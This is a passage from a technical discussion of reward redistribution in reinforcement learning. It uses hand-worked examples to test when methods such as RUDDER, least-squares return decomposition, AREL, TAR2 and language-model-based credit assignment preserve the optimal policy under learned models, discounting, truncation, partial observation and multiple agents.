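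A learner that has both sets of rewards can correct the estimate by adding H back. Just before step two, H is 6 for x and 8 for y after K, and 2 for x and 4 for y after N. Adding it gives 1 for x and 2 for y, as in the original task. Look-ahead advice similarly adds the potential back before comparing actions. But this recovers the original reward-to-go, so it also brings back any delay that the redistribution was supposed to remove.

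It is simpler to require causality from the start, as Forbes and colleagues do for exploration bonuses. Most of the bonuses they review satisfy this condition. The main exception is empowerment, which is calculated partly from future actions. It rewards an agent for reaching states where its actions strongly influence what happens next.

### Why RUDDER prefers differences of predictions

Causality also limits how a trained network's prediction can be turned into rewards. RUDDER uses the differences between successive predictions, which are causal. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also describe two alternatives, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which need not be causal because they can use later steps. Integrated gradients move gradually from a neutral input to the actual one and add up how much each part of the input changes the prediction along the way. Layer-wise relevance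 propagation passes the prediction backward through the network and divides it among the inputs.

The RUDDER paper recommends differences of predictions because of variance. It treats the dependence on later steps as randomness in the reward. With differences of predictions, all the randomness of the return moves into the compensation at the end. With integrated gradients, the variance can be even larger than in the original task. Relevance propagation leaves the variance unchanged if it divides the actual return, but adds variance if it divides the predicted return, because the rewards depend on the path the episode takes later.

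Variance is only part of the problem, as another hand-worked example shows. Suppose an agent can take a key and then go left or right. Going left costs a toll of 7 but leads to a treasure worth 10 if the agent has the key. Let k = 1 if it took the key and l = 1 if it went left. A perfect predictor of the return is then

F(k, l) = 10kl − 7l

With "no key, right" as the neutral input, integrated gradients divide the treasure equally between the two actions. For "key, left", they assign 5 to the key and 5 − 7 = −2 to going left, for a total of 3. For "key, right", both rewards are 0. An agent that has the key and learns from the reward-to-go gets −2 for left and 0 for right, so it goes right and gives up a return of 3. This happens even though the predictor is perfect, the totals are exact, and the state records the key. The dependence on the future only adds noise to the agent's first choice,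 but it biases the second in a way that averaging can't remove.

Differences of predictions avoid this. If the policy goes left half the time, the predicted return after taking the key is 1.5. Going left then earns 1.5 and going right earns −1.5, so the gap is 3, as it should be. However, the network must predict the final return at every step, including early ones where much is still uncertain, whereas the other two methods need only a prediction at the end.

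RUDDER's experiments included a non-causal option that spread the compensation evenly over all steps instead of giving it at the end, so each reward depended partly on how the episode would turn out. If the network's predictions were the same for every episode, this would be the same as spreading the return evenly. In an episode of 100 steps, the last action would then keep only a hundredth of its effect on the reward-to-go. The effect would still have the right sign, and the noise would shrink by the same factor, so the action would be as hard to judge as if the whole return had arrived at the end.

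## Does the guarantee survive a learned redistribution that is only approximately right?

The invariance theorem requires every episode to keep its total. A network trained to predict returns doesn't ensure this, because the rewards it produces add up to its own prediction. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), for example, describes a version of RUDDER that takes the differences between an LSTM's successive predictions as rewards. They sum to the last prediction, which only approximates the return. An agent that trains on such rewards maximises a slightly different objective from the original one. How much return it can lose depends on how wrong the totals are and in which episodes. (The small numerical examples below are again worked out by hand.)

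### The cost of wrong totals

Suppose the learned rewards for each sequence add up to within ε of its expected return. A policy's expected total is an average over sequences, with the same weights in both tasks, so it is also off by at most ε. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy in the original task and Ĵ(π) its expected total under the learned rewards. If π* is the best policy for J and π̂ the best for Ĵ, then

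J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π*) − ε ≥ J(π*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy under the learned rewards. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε. If training stops at a policy whose Ĵ is δ below the maximum, the loss is at most 2ε + δ. Setting ε to zero recovers RUDDER's Theorem 1.

In the two-step task, K followed by y returns 6 and K followed by x returns 5. If the model underestimates the first by 0.6 and overestimates the second by 0.6, their totals become 5.4 and 5.6. The agent then chooses x, which returns 1 less than the best plan, just under the limit of 1.2. If every error were smaller than 0.5, the best plan would still have the highest total.

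Errors can change which policy is optimal only if they differ from one another. A model that overestimates every return by 10 has an ε of 10, but the optimal policy stays the same. More generally, if all errors lie between *a* and *b*, the loss is at most *b* − *a*.

Small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the return. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives how fast this error grows for models that predict both future states and rewards. Without discounting, the error from the reward model grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the error from wrongly predicted states can grow with the square of that number. A redistribution model works on states that actually occurred, so only the reward model's error applies. Even so, an error of 0.01 per step can reach 10 over 1,000 steps, which allows a loss of up to 20 in return.

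If the errors were independent and averaged zero, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be off by only about 0.3. But consecutive steps are often similar, so a model that misjudges one may well misjudge the next. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, measured the correlation between successive rewards in eleven simulated control tasks and found that it was above 0.9 in three.

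Defining rewards as differences between successive predictions avoids this build-up. An error in one intermediate prediction raises one reward and lowers the next by the same amount, so the error in the total is the error in the last prediction. The misplaced reward can still mislead a learner that uses only immediate rewards.

### From old episodes to new ones

The 2ε bound needs a limit on the error in every possible sequence. Training provides only a low average squared error over recorded episodes, which is a weaker condition.

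Suppose N followed by x occurs in one of 1,000 recorded episodes of the two-step task. The model predicts a return of 7 for that episode instead of 1, and is exact on all the others. Its mean squared error is only 36/1,000 = 0.036, a root mean squared error of about 0.19. But N followed by x now has the highest predicted return, and an agent that adopts this plan gets 5 less than the optimal return.

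The average error on old data does give a bound for a new policy if the data cover what that policy does. Let *c* be the largest ratio between a sequence's probability under the new policy and its frequency in the data. Then

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ √(c × mean squared error)

In the example, *c* is 1,000 and the bound is 6, which equals the error. In long episodes, *c* can be very large. If the data come from random choices between two actions at each of 20 steps, a policy that always follows one path makes that path about a million times as likely. If the data never contain a sequence that the new policy produces, there is no bound.

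The agent can check part of the error itself. Write e(π) for Ĵ(π) − J(π), the amount by which the model overestimates a policy. The same chain of inequalities gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ e(π̂) − e(π*)

The agent can estimate e(π̂) by comparing predicted and actual totals in its own new episodes. It can't estimate e(π*), because it doesn't know the best policy. The agent tends to discover overestimates because it pursues them. A single new episode of N followed by x would show that the prediction of 7 is wrong. But if the model underestimated K followed by y at 4.9, an agent that had correctly learned that K followed by x is worth 5 would try K followed by y only through exploration.

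Arjona-Medina and colleagues store episodes with unexpected delayed rewards in a separate buffer and train RUDDER's LSTM more often on the episodes it predicts worst. This can reduce the maximum error as well as the average, but only among episodes the agent has already experienced.

*Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* gives an explicit error bound for learned redistribution. The method divides an episode into *N* segments and trains a network to make the discounted rewards in each segment add up to that segment's return. After *n* training updates, the error in any policy's value is at most proportional to N × n^(−1/4) (Theorem 1), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates. By the argument above, the best policy under the learned rewards is within twice the bound of the optimum.

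The proof assumes that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/√n, and it applies this training error to the episodes of every policy. It therefore doesn't cover a model whose error levels off above zero, or a policy whose episodes differ from those in training.

The network in that method also receives each segment's actual total as an input, so it divides a known total instead of predicting one. This should make accurate totals easier to learn. The paper tested the method on a simulated computing cluster that adjusts its power use to help balance the electricity grid. With redistribution, the average score for following the grid's signal rose from 0.799 to 0.926. The method also did better than an even split and a RUDDER-based redistribution. These scores measure control of the cluster, though, not how far the learned totals were from the true ones.

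### Paying the difference at the end

RUDDER can make the totals exact without making the model exact. If the network assigns rewards h₁, …, h_T, the agent receives one more reward after its last action:

compensation = G − (h₁ + … + h_T)

The episode's total is then G whatever the network predicts, even if the network is untrained. The invariance theorem therefore applies in full, and we don't need to bound ε.

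The table applies this to the wrong model from the two-step task, which predicts 5.5 after K alone, 5.6 after K followed by x, and 5.4 after K followed by y.

| Actions | First reward | Second reward | Compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, x | 5.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 5 |
| K, y | 5.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |

A learner that adds up the reward-to-go gets −0.5 for x and 0.5 for y, and correctly chooses y. But RUDDER's simplest learner, which averages immediate rewards, gets 0.1 for x and −0.1 for y, and wrongly chooses x. Compensation corrects the objective, but it helps only learners that include it in their estimates. The simplest learner still depends on a good model or a separate estimate of κ, the expected future reward, which is −0.6 after x and 0.6 after y.

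The drawback is that any part of the return the network fails to predict still arrives late. If an untrained network outputs zero at every step, the compensation is the whole return and the agent faces the original delayed task. Even if the network explains 90 percent of the variance in returns, the compensation's standard deviation is about 32 percent of the return's.

Some of this drawback remains even with a perfect model. In the earlier example, an unrecorded coin flip decides whether the return is 0 or 10. The best prediction is 5, so the compensation is −5 or 5. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that early in training they can't tell the model's errors from random reward. Averaging over many episodes makes it possible to tell them apart, because a perfect model's compensation averages zero for every final state and action. In the coin example, about 70 episodes would reduce the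 standard error of that average to 0.6. A designer who knew that the model was perfect could drop the compensation.

Spreading the compensation evenly over all steps, the non-causal option from the previous section, moves part of the correction earlier. In the table above, each of the two steps would receive half the compensation, so the immediate reward would be −0.2 for x and 0.2 for y, and even the simplest learner would choose y. But the benefit shrinks as episodes get longer. In an episode of *n* steps, the same choice would give y a higher immediate reward than x only if *n* were less than 6.

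### Using the model's output alone

Many later methods discard the original reward and train the agent on the model's output without compensation. The basic version is least-squares return decomposition. It assigns a reward R̂(s, a) to each state-action pair and minimises the average of

(G − [R̂(s₁, a₁) + … + R̂(s_T, a_T)])²

over recorded episodes. This assumes that the return is at least approximately a sum of rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. The two-step task satisfies the assumption, so the fit can be exact.

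When the assumption fails, more data doesn't help. Suppose the second state still does not record the first action, but K followed by x returns 10, K followed by y returns 0, and N returns 6 either way. With equal amounts of data on all four plans, the best fit gives K followed by x a total of 7.5 and N followed by x a total of 8.5. The agent chooses N and gets 6 instead of 10.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, address a practical problem with this method, which is that computing the loss requires every step of a long episode. Their model predicts the return from a random subset of *m* steps and multiplies the subset's sum by T/m. Their Theorem 1 shows that this adds a penalty to the least-squares loss:

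T² × (variance of the rewards within the episode) × (1/m) × (1 − (m − 1)/(T − 1))

The penalty disappears when m = T, but with smaller subsets it can favour wrong totals. Suppose a 100-step episode returns 10 because of one action, and the model correctly assigns the whole 10 to that action. A subset of 10 steps includes the action one time in ten. The scaled-up prediction is 100 when the action is included and 0 when it isn't, so the average squared error is 900. If the model assigned only 1 to the action, the average squared error would fall to 90, although the total would be 9 too low. Spreading the reward evenly, at 0.1 per step, would give an average squared error of zero.

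The theorem and propositions in that paper concern the loss function. They show, for instance, that the new loss is never smaller than the original, but they don't bound the return of the resulting policy. Xiao and Jiao describe the method as preserving the optimal policy, but these results don't establish that. In experiments on simulated robots with all reward given at the end of each episode, Ren and colleagues report substantial improvements over earlier methods and found the variance penalty crucial to performance.

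With subsets of a single step (m = 1), the method reduces to uniform redistribution, which doesn't need a trained model. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) proposed this scheme in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*. The reward for a state-action pair is the average return of all recorded episodes that contain it. Ren and colleagues prove that the best fit for m = 1 is this average divided by *T*, if all episodes have the same length and the model can represent any reward function. Their result doesn't imply that these rewards preserve the optimal policy.

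*Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that its method, AREL, leaves the optimal policy unchanged if every trajectory keeps its exact return. But AREL fits its rewards by regression, so the theorem applies only if the regression error is zero, as the paper acknowledges. The training loss also includes the variance of the rewards within each episode, multiplied by a weight that the experiments set to 20. The paper notes that the regression error and the variance generally can't both be zero, so minimizing the combined loss usually doesn't preserve the returns exactly. Another theorem bounds the combined loss, assuming that each step's prediction is unbiased, but it doesn't bound how much worse the resulting policy can perform.

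The table gives the totals each method would assign in the original two-step task after fitting equal amounts of data on all four plans. AREL's model, unlike the others, can use earlier steps, so its row assumes that the second reward may depend on both actions.

| Method | K, x | K, y | N, x | N, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Least squares | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Random subsets of one step | 4.25 | 4.75 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
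| AREL's loss with a weight of 20 | 5.45 | 5.55 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| Gangwani and colleagues' averages | 8.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Every row ranks the plans correctly, so the agent still chooses the best plan here even though most of the totals are wrong. But AREL's loss shrinks the advantage of y over x from 1 to 0.09, which leaves little margin for further errors.

The averages also depend on how the data were collected. In the mixed replay buffer from the previous section, episodes with x have the higher average return, so the scheme of Gangwani and colleagues would favour K followed by x. Least squares would still recover the correct totals.

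In AREL's experiments, the variance penalty helped, although it pulls the totals away from the true returns. In a task where agents push a ball to a target, they did much worse with a penalty weight of 0, 1 or 10,000 than with a moderate one. Rewards that are easy to learn from can apparently be worth some error in the totals.

In its StarCraft experiments, AREL also kept part of the original reward, adding 0.2 times the true return at the end of each episode to 0.8 times the predicted rewards. An error of ε in the predicted total then becomes 0.8ε, and the bound on the loss falls from 2ε to 1.6ε. On one map, the win rate was about 10 percent lower with predicted rewards alone. Overall, AREL matched or beat the three other redistribution methods it was compared with, including RUDDER and the scheme of Gangwani and colleagues.

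Xiao and Jiao add an estimate of uncertainty by training a model to predict both a mean and a standard deviation for the reward at each step. To train it, they take the true return, subtract rewards sampled from the model for all the other steps, and compare the remainder with the prediction for the step in question. The difference is the error in the episode's total plus sampling noise. The fitted standard deviation is therefore larger for states and actions that occur in badly predicted episodes, and those episodes influence the fit less. With the standard deviation fixed at 1 and no sampling noise, the method reduces to least squares. The method measures the mismatch on recorded data but does not bound the error in new episodes. Xiao and Jiao report faster learning and better policies on standard control benchmarks.

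### Retraining and stored rewards

Most of these methods retrain the model while the agent learns. Without compensation, each version of the model defines a slightly different objective, so the best policy can change between versions.

Retraining can also correct a poor fit. In the example where least squares led the agent to choose N for a return of 6, suppose the agent now chooses N 90 percent of the time and x 90 percent of the time. A model fitted only to these new episodes assigns a total of 9.1 to K followed by x and 6.1 to N followed by x, so the agent switches to the better plan. The model's assumption is still false, but the model now fits the alternatives to the current policy more accurately.

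*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods that revise rewards during training and separates those that add to the task reward, replace it or redistribute it. Shaping theorems apply directly only to additions, so a redistribution method needs its own proof or an explicit equivalence to an addition. The history potential provides that equivalence for exact causal redistributions without discounting. Bahrpeyma defines redistribution as keeping the total reward fixed, so a learned model without compensation fits his description of replacement better, even if its designers call it redistribution.

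If the rewards in a stored episode come from different versions of the model, their total can be wrong even if each version is exact. In the key task, the old redistribution gave 3 for taking the key and 7 for then going left, while the new one gives 10 and 0. If the buffer keeps the old reward for taking the key but recalculates the next one, the total is 3 + 0 = 3. Leaving the key returns 4, so the agent leaves it and gives up a return of 10.

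Bahrpeyma describes two consistent options for shaping, and the same reasoning applies to redistribution. The first is to store every reward as originally received. Each episode then keeps its total, but a learner that samples single steps combines rewards from many versions of the model. The second is to recalculate every reward in an episode with the current model, as AREL does whenever it samples stored episodes. This keeps each episode consistent, but every update changes all the values the agent has to learn. Returns calculated over several steps also need rewards from a single version.

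He suggests updating the reward rule only at set intervals, and clearing or reweighting the replay buffer each time. This limits the mismatch but wastes data. Algorithms that discard their data after each update avoid the buffer problem, but their targets still change. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options.

### Clipping and normalising the rewards

Designers often rescale or clip rewards to keep training stable. Dividing every reward by the same positive number preserves the ranking of policies. Clipping, which caps each reward at some limit, can change the ranking, and its effect depends on where the redistribution has placed the reward.

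Suppose the key plan's return of 10 arrives as a single reward, while the return of 4 for leaving the key arrives as 2 at each of two steps. Both returns are exactly correct. If the designer then clips every reward to at most 1, the key plan's return becomes 1 and the return for leaving the key becomes 2, so the agent leaves the key. If all the reward came at the end, the two plans would tie at 1 after clipping.

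In their Atari experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues divided rewards by the largest reward so far, instead of using the usual clipping, which reduces every reward to its sign. Dividing keeps the ratios between rewards and lets the agent recognise a large delayed reward. But the divisor can change during training, so stored rewards may be on different scales.

Subtracting the average reward from every step is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if all episodes have the same length. If one plan earns 4 in 10 steps and another earns 5 in 20, subtracting 0.2 per step leaves 2 for the first and 1 for the second, which reverses their ranking.

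Compensation also requires the model's rewards and the compensation to have the same scale. With the wrong model in the two-step task, multiplying the model's rewards by 10 but leaving the compensation unchanged gives 54.6 for K followed by y and 55.4 for K followed by x, so x again scores higher. Bahrpeyma warns of a related problem with shaping, where normalising the combined reward during training can change the balance between the task reward and the added term. He suggests monitoring the two separately.

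The designer can prevent most of these errors by clipping or rescaling the model's rewards first and then calculating the compensation from the altered rewards. The total is then exact again, as long as the compensation itself is not clipped. The more reward the clipping removes, the more of the return arrives at the end.

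## Does it survive discounting, cut-off episodes, partial observation and several agents?

An exact total settles which policy is best only if one agent maximises the undiscounted sum of rewards over complete episodes. In other settings, a redistribution has to preserve something else. (As before, the small numerical examples are worked out by hand.)

### Discounting

With discounting, a redistribution that preserves every undiscounted return can still change the optimal policy. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can earn 10 after 100 steps or 5 after 10 steps. The discounted values are 10 × 0.99^100 ≈ 3.66 and 5 × 0.99^10 ≈ 4.52, so the agent prefers the 5. If a redistribution moves both rewards to step 0, their discounted values become 10 and 5, and the agent prefers the 10.

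With discounting, the new rewards must keep the discounted sum. Counting steps from 0, this means

Σ γ^t R′_t = Σ γ^t R_t

The earlier proof then works with the discounted return in place of G. A reward moved *k* steps earlier must be multiplied by γ^k, and one moved *k* steps later must be divided by γ^k. When moved to step 0, the two rewards in the example become 3.66 and 4.52, so their order stays the same.

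The link to shaping also carries over. Let H start at 0 and follow the rule

H_{t+1} = (H_t + R′_t − R_t) / γ

Rearranging gives R′_t = R_t + γH_{t+1} − H_t. If the redistribution is causal, this is the discounted shaping formula with H as a history potential. H behaves like a loan with interest. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 given in advance is offset by removing about 2.73 of reward 100 steps later. The discounted sums match if and only if H returns to zero at the end of the episode.

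Whether the reversal in the example is a mistake depends on why the designer discounts. If each step carries a 1 percent risk that the process stops for good, a late reward is worth less, and the redistribution makes the agent prefer the worse plan. But designers often discount only to make training more stable, then judge the agent by its undiscounted total. In that case the plan that earns 10 is better than the plan that earns 5, and moving both rewards to the start corrects the original discounted task's preference for the worse one.

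This correction isn't reliable, though. Moving only the 5 to the start would increase the wrong plan's lead, with a discounted value of 5 against 3.66. A redistribution can also reverse a correct ranking. If two plans earn 10 and 8 after 20 steps, their discounted values are 8.18 and 6.54. Moving the 10 to step 30 lowers the first plan's value to 7.40, and moving the 8 to the start raises the second's to 8. If rewards are never negative and all arrive within 100 steps, the plan with the largest total is certain to stay ahead only if its total is more than 2.7 times every other plan's.

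### Matching the discounted sum in segments

*Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* proves that it is enough to match the discounted sum in each segment of an episode, counting the discount from the start of the segment. A segment that starts at step *t* contributes γ^t times its own sum to the discounted return, so matching every segment's sum preserves the return along every trajectory, not just on average. It also preserves the discounted reward-to-go at the start of each segment.

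The paper's computing cluster makes a scheduling decision every 50 milliseconds and follows a grid signal that changes every 2 seconds, so each segment has 40 steps. The reward for following the signal arrives at the last step, but penalties for slow responses can arrive at any step. If γ is 0.99 and a designer spreads each segment's undiscounted total evenly, the discounted value of a last-step reward of 1 rises from 0.68 to 0.83, while that of a first-step penalty of 1 falls from 1 to 0.83. The agent's objective would give more weight to following the signal and less to early penalties than the designer intended. To keep the discounted sum the same, the designer must replace the last-step reward with 40 rewards of about 0.0204 each instead of 0.025.

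The condition does not require causality. At γ = 1, the redistribution described earlier, which gives twice the return and then subtracts the return once, satisfies the condition if the whole episode is one segment. A learner that uses the reward-to-go can therefore still choose the wrong action within a segment.

### Conserving the total and discounting afterwards

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) keeps each episode's undiscounted total reward the same and lets the learning algorithm discount the new rewards. Its method, explanatory world models (EWM), uses a language model to list the earlier events that explain each outcome and give each event a weight. A fixed rule drops events with low weights, rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, and divides the outcome's reward in those proportions. If an event has an explanation of its own, the rule can pass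 that event's share back to the events that explain it, up to a set depth. These steps preserve the total exactly, even when the explanations are poor.

In one example from Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools, the agent receives a reward of 4 at the end of the episode: 0.5 for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2 for stone. At depth 1, the rule moves the reward to those three achievements. At depth 2, it also moves reward to actions that made them possible, such as placing a table and making a pickaxe.

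Moving a reward in time can greatly change the discounted objective. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 4 at step 500 is worth 0.026 at the start of the episode. If the reward moves to step 50, it is worth 2.42, about 92 times as much. To keep the discounted sum the same, the redistribution rule would have to shrink the reward at step 50 to about 0.04.

Corcoll and colleagues aim partly to escape discounting, which favours recent actions whether or not they mattered. In their Crafter experiments, all the reward for technology achievements arrived at the end of the episode, and the maximum episode length ranged from 150 to 1,000 steps. PPO alone performed about as well as a random policy. EWM earned more than LaRe, another method that uses a language model to assign credit, at every length, and about twice as much at 1,000 steps.

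These training runs used depth 1, which puts the reward roughly where the game gave it before the experimenters moved it to the end. The advantage over PPO could therefore come from assigning reward to the right actions, from losing much less of it to discounting, or both, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

Greater depth can remove the incentive for later actions, because when an event's reward is passed further back, none of it stays with that event. If making a pickaxe fully explains getting the stone, the stone's reward moves to the pickaxe step. Once the agent has the pickaxe, a learner that uses the reward-to-go gains nothing by mining. Greater depth therefore brings back the problem of rewards that depend on the future.

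In the paper's online video-recommendation task, a rule taken from the explanations blocked certain recommendations, and average return rose from 3.8 to as much as 13.2. This experiment didn't test redistribution, and Corcoll and colleagues warn against crediting redistribution with the gain. In a test on recorded video sessions, they redistributed the outcome, discounted the result with γ = 0.95, and used it to weight training examples. This procedure imitates some recorded choices more strongly than others instead of maximising return, so the invariance theorem doesn't cover it.

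### Episodes that end early

Suppose a job takes 150 steps and then gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.8. A redistribution gives 8 when the agent starts the job, then 2 if it succeeds or −8 if it fails. The agent could instead do a quick task with a reward of 3. If every training episode stops at step 100, the agent receives the 8 but never the later 2 or −8. The quick task then has the higher total under the original rewards (3 against 0), but the job has the higher total under the redistributed rewards (8 against 3).

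The right correction depends on why the episode stops. If step 100 is a real deadline, an unfinished job is worth nothing, so the final reward must subtract the 8 the agent received early. Setting the final potential to zero has the same effect. The subtraction must also apply if the agent can end the episode itself, or it could start a job, quit and keep the 8.

If the designer stops episodes only to collect data in convenient pieces, the unfinished job is still worth 8, and the redistributed reward already given for it should not be subtracted. The learner should add an estimate of the future reward at the point where the data stop. The job's total is then 0 + 8 with the original rewards and 8 + 0 with the redistributed rewards. Adding an estimate from the original task to the redistributed rewards would give 8 + 8 = 16, which counts the job twice.

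When rewards move later, the agent can lose reward instead of keeping too much. Wang and colleagues delay each reward by *k* steps and deliver all remaining rewards at the last step. Their printed formula for this final total includes only *k* rewards, but *k* + 1 remain: the one due at that step and the *k* that would have arrived later. In a three-step episode with a delay of one, the agent never receives the second reward. Including the missing reward makes the delayed task return-equivalent.

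Redistributing reward only within fixed chunks limits how much an early stop can change the return. If each chunk keeps its total, stopping at a boundary leaves the return unchanged, and stopping inside a chunk affects only that chunk's reward. But reward can't move between chunks, so if a treasure comes 1,000 steps after the key and each chunk has 512 steps, none of the treasure's reward can move back to the key.

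Corcoll and colleagues argue that their rule can work on partial episodes because intermediate events can link a late reward to much earlier actions. The rule only moves reward that the agent has already received, so it never gives out reward that a later step must cancel. However, it can reward an early action only if the learner still has the data for that step.

### Risk, entropy and KL penalties

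A designer may care about more than the average return. In the earlier choice between a safe action that returns 4 and a risky one that returns 0 or 10, suppose the agent may take only actions whose return falls below 2 in at most 10 percent of episodes. The risky action returns 0 in half of all episodes, so the agent may not take it.

Redistributing the realised return preserves each policy's whole distribution of returns, so the risky action still breaks the limit, but it appears to comply if we redistribute the expected return, because that preserves only the mean. This difference also matters for any objective that depends on the variance or the worst outcomes.

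Even with realised returns, the agent must apply the limit to the return of the whole episode. If the redistribution pays 4 before the choice and subtracts it afterwards, the reward-to-go is 0 for the safe action and −4 or 6 for the risky one. A learner that applied the limit of 2 to these values would reject the safe action too.

Many algorithms also add terms that depend on the policy itself. An entropy bonus grows as the policy's choices become more random, and a KL penalty grows as its action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy. For a given policy, these terms depend on the states it visits and the probabilities it assigns, which redistribution doesn't change. If the designer leaves the terms alone, each policy's expected return, including the bonus or penalty, stays the same, and so does the best policy.

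With these terms, the size of the gap between actions matters. In the two-step task, y earns 1 more than x. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy chooses y with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent. Under the redistribution that pays half the return at each step, the gap in reward-to-go is only 0.5, and a learner that relies on reward-to-go chooses y about 62 percent of the time. Without the bonus, it would choose y every time under both the original and the redistributed rewards. Multiplying the rewards by a constant without adjusting the bonus has a similar effect.

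### Partial observation

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives observations that may not reveal the full state. Wang and colleagues call two POMDPs return-equivalent if they have the same observations, actions and observation probabilities, and if each policy has the same expected return in both from every first observation. They state in Theorem F.1 that such POMDPs have the same optimal policies, for the same reason as in the fully observed case. The definition constrains only expected returns, so return-equivalent POMDPs can differ in risk.

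The theorem allows policies with memory but, as before, not policies that take past rewards as an input. This restriction matters more when the state is hidden, because a reward can carry information about it. Suppose a prize of 1 is placed at random behind one of two doors and stays there for two attempts. An agent that sees its first reward knows which door to choose next, so it earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 on average. If both rewards arrive at the end, the agent learns nothing from the first attempt and earns only 1 on average. Delaying the rewards leaves the total unchanged for any fixed sequence of choices, but the agent can no longer carry out its best policy, which depends on seeing the first reward before the second attempt.

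Conversely, a designer who knows where the prize is could redistribute reward in a way that reveals its location early. An agent that takes rewards as input might come to rely on this signal and fail when it is absent.

Delayed rewards alone do not make memory necessary for acting well. Wang and colleagues used a task in which the agent had to identify which of eight intervals contained the current observation. They found that longer delays lowered returns, but networks with memory did no better than a network without it, because the best action still depended only on the current observation.

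### Several agents

When a team shares one reward, a designer can move it in time or split it among the agents. If every agent receives the same redistributed team reward, they all still maximise the team's return, and the original proof applies to the team's joint policy. If each agent receives only a share, the agents may pursue different goals even when the shares add up to the right total. *Agent-time Attention For Sparse Rewards Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (She, Gupta and Kochenderfer, 2022) uses a simple example to show that individual and shared redistributed rewards can motivate different policies.

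Suppose a footballer can shoot, which scores with probability 0.5, or pass to a teammate, who then scores with probability 0.8. A goal earns the team 1. The table gives the first player's expected reward under four rules.

| Reward for the first player | Shoot | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| The full team reward | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A fixed half of the team reward | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| The whole reward if this player scores | 0.5 | 0 |
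| The full team reward, plus the whole reward again if this player scores | 1 | 0.8 |

Giving each player a fixed share of the team's reward only rescales the player's reward, so passing remains better. But if the scorer gets all the reward, the player should shoot, even though the two players' rewards still add up to the team's. If the players split the reward for the teammate's goal, passing is worthwhile only when the passer gets more than 62.5 percent of it.

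In *TAR2*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) split a team's final reward over both time and agents. Their model assigns a weight to each step and, within each step, a weight to each agent. The step weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at every step. At each step, each agent receives the actual return multiplied by both weights, so the redistributed rewards add up to the actual return even if the model is poor. AREL's guarantee, by contrast, requires a perfect fit. In a revised version, *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they criticise earlier methods because their guarantees depend on the accuracy of a learned model.

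The TAR2 paper also claims that the method preserves the optimal policy. The proof sets γ to 1, adds each agent's share to the original reward, and writes the share as the change in a potential. That potential is the episode's final return multiplied by the sum of the agent's weights so far. The shaping theorem requires the potential to be a function of the state, but this one depends on how the episode ends. Writing the share in this form doesn't by itself prove that the optimal policy is preserved, because any sequence of extra rewards is the change in its own running sum. That includes the bonus that led Randløv and Alstrøm's agent to ride in a loop.

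The potential also ends at the agent's share of the return instead of at zero. As a result, in the last row of the table, adding the scorer's reward to the team reward makes shooting the better choice, even though the scorer's reward satisfies both of TAR2's constraints on the weights.

A second claim is that each agent's policy gradient keeps its direction. The proof shows that an agent maximises δG, where δ is its share of the return G, between 0 and 1. It then treats δ as constant, although δ can differ between episodes. In the football example, switching from shooting to passing raises the team's expected return by 0.3 but lowers the player's own share by 0.5 if the scorer gets everything, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. Both claims hold if each agent's share of the return is a fixed positive fraction, for example if all agents receive equal weights at every step, because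 the method then only moves reward in time.

Kapoor and colleagues see a similar risk in one of their comparison methods, where rewarding each agent at the end of the episode for its individual contribution can make agents greedy and discourage cooperation. TAR2's learned weights may avoid the problem in practice, but the constraints on the weights don't rule it out.

In experiments on three football tasks and three simulated battles, agents trained with TAR2 earned more reward than those trained with any of the four other redistribution methods tested. Performance became unstable without the step that makes the redistributed rewards add up to the true return, so matching the total exactly seems to help. However, the agents trained with γ = 0.99 in episodes of up to 100 steps, while the proof requires γ = 1. Even with fixed shares, moving reward from the end to the start of a 100-step episode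 would multiply its discounted value by about 2.7.

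## Does the guarantee hold when reward is spread over a language model's reasoning?

When developers train a language model to solve maths problems, the model writes out a chain of reasoning, gives an answer, and receives a single reward for a correct answer. Each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and one response can contain thousands of them. The invariance theorem applies to this task without difficulty. But some recent methods attach weights to the tokens' gradients instead of giving the tokens rewards, and the theorem doesn't cover those weights. (The small numerical examples are again worked out by hand.)

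### One reward after thousands of tokens

The state is the question plus all the text so far. Choosing a token adds it to the text, so the next state is certain and the state contains the whole history. A potential that depends on the history is therefore an ordinary state potential, so Q-learning's confusion of K with N in the two-step task can't arise here.

RUDDER's optimal redistribution is also simpler for a language model. The Q-value of a token is the value of the text up to and including that token, so each token's reward is the change it makes in the expected final score. Rewards that depend on later tokens can still mislead a learner that uses the reward-to-go.

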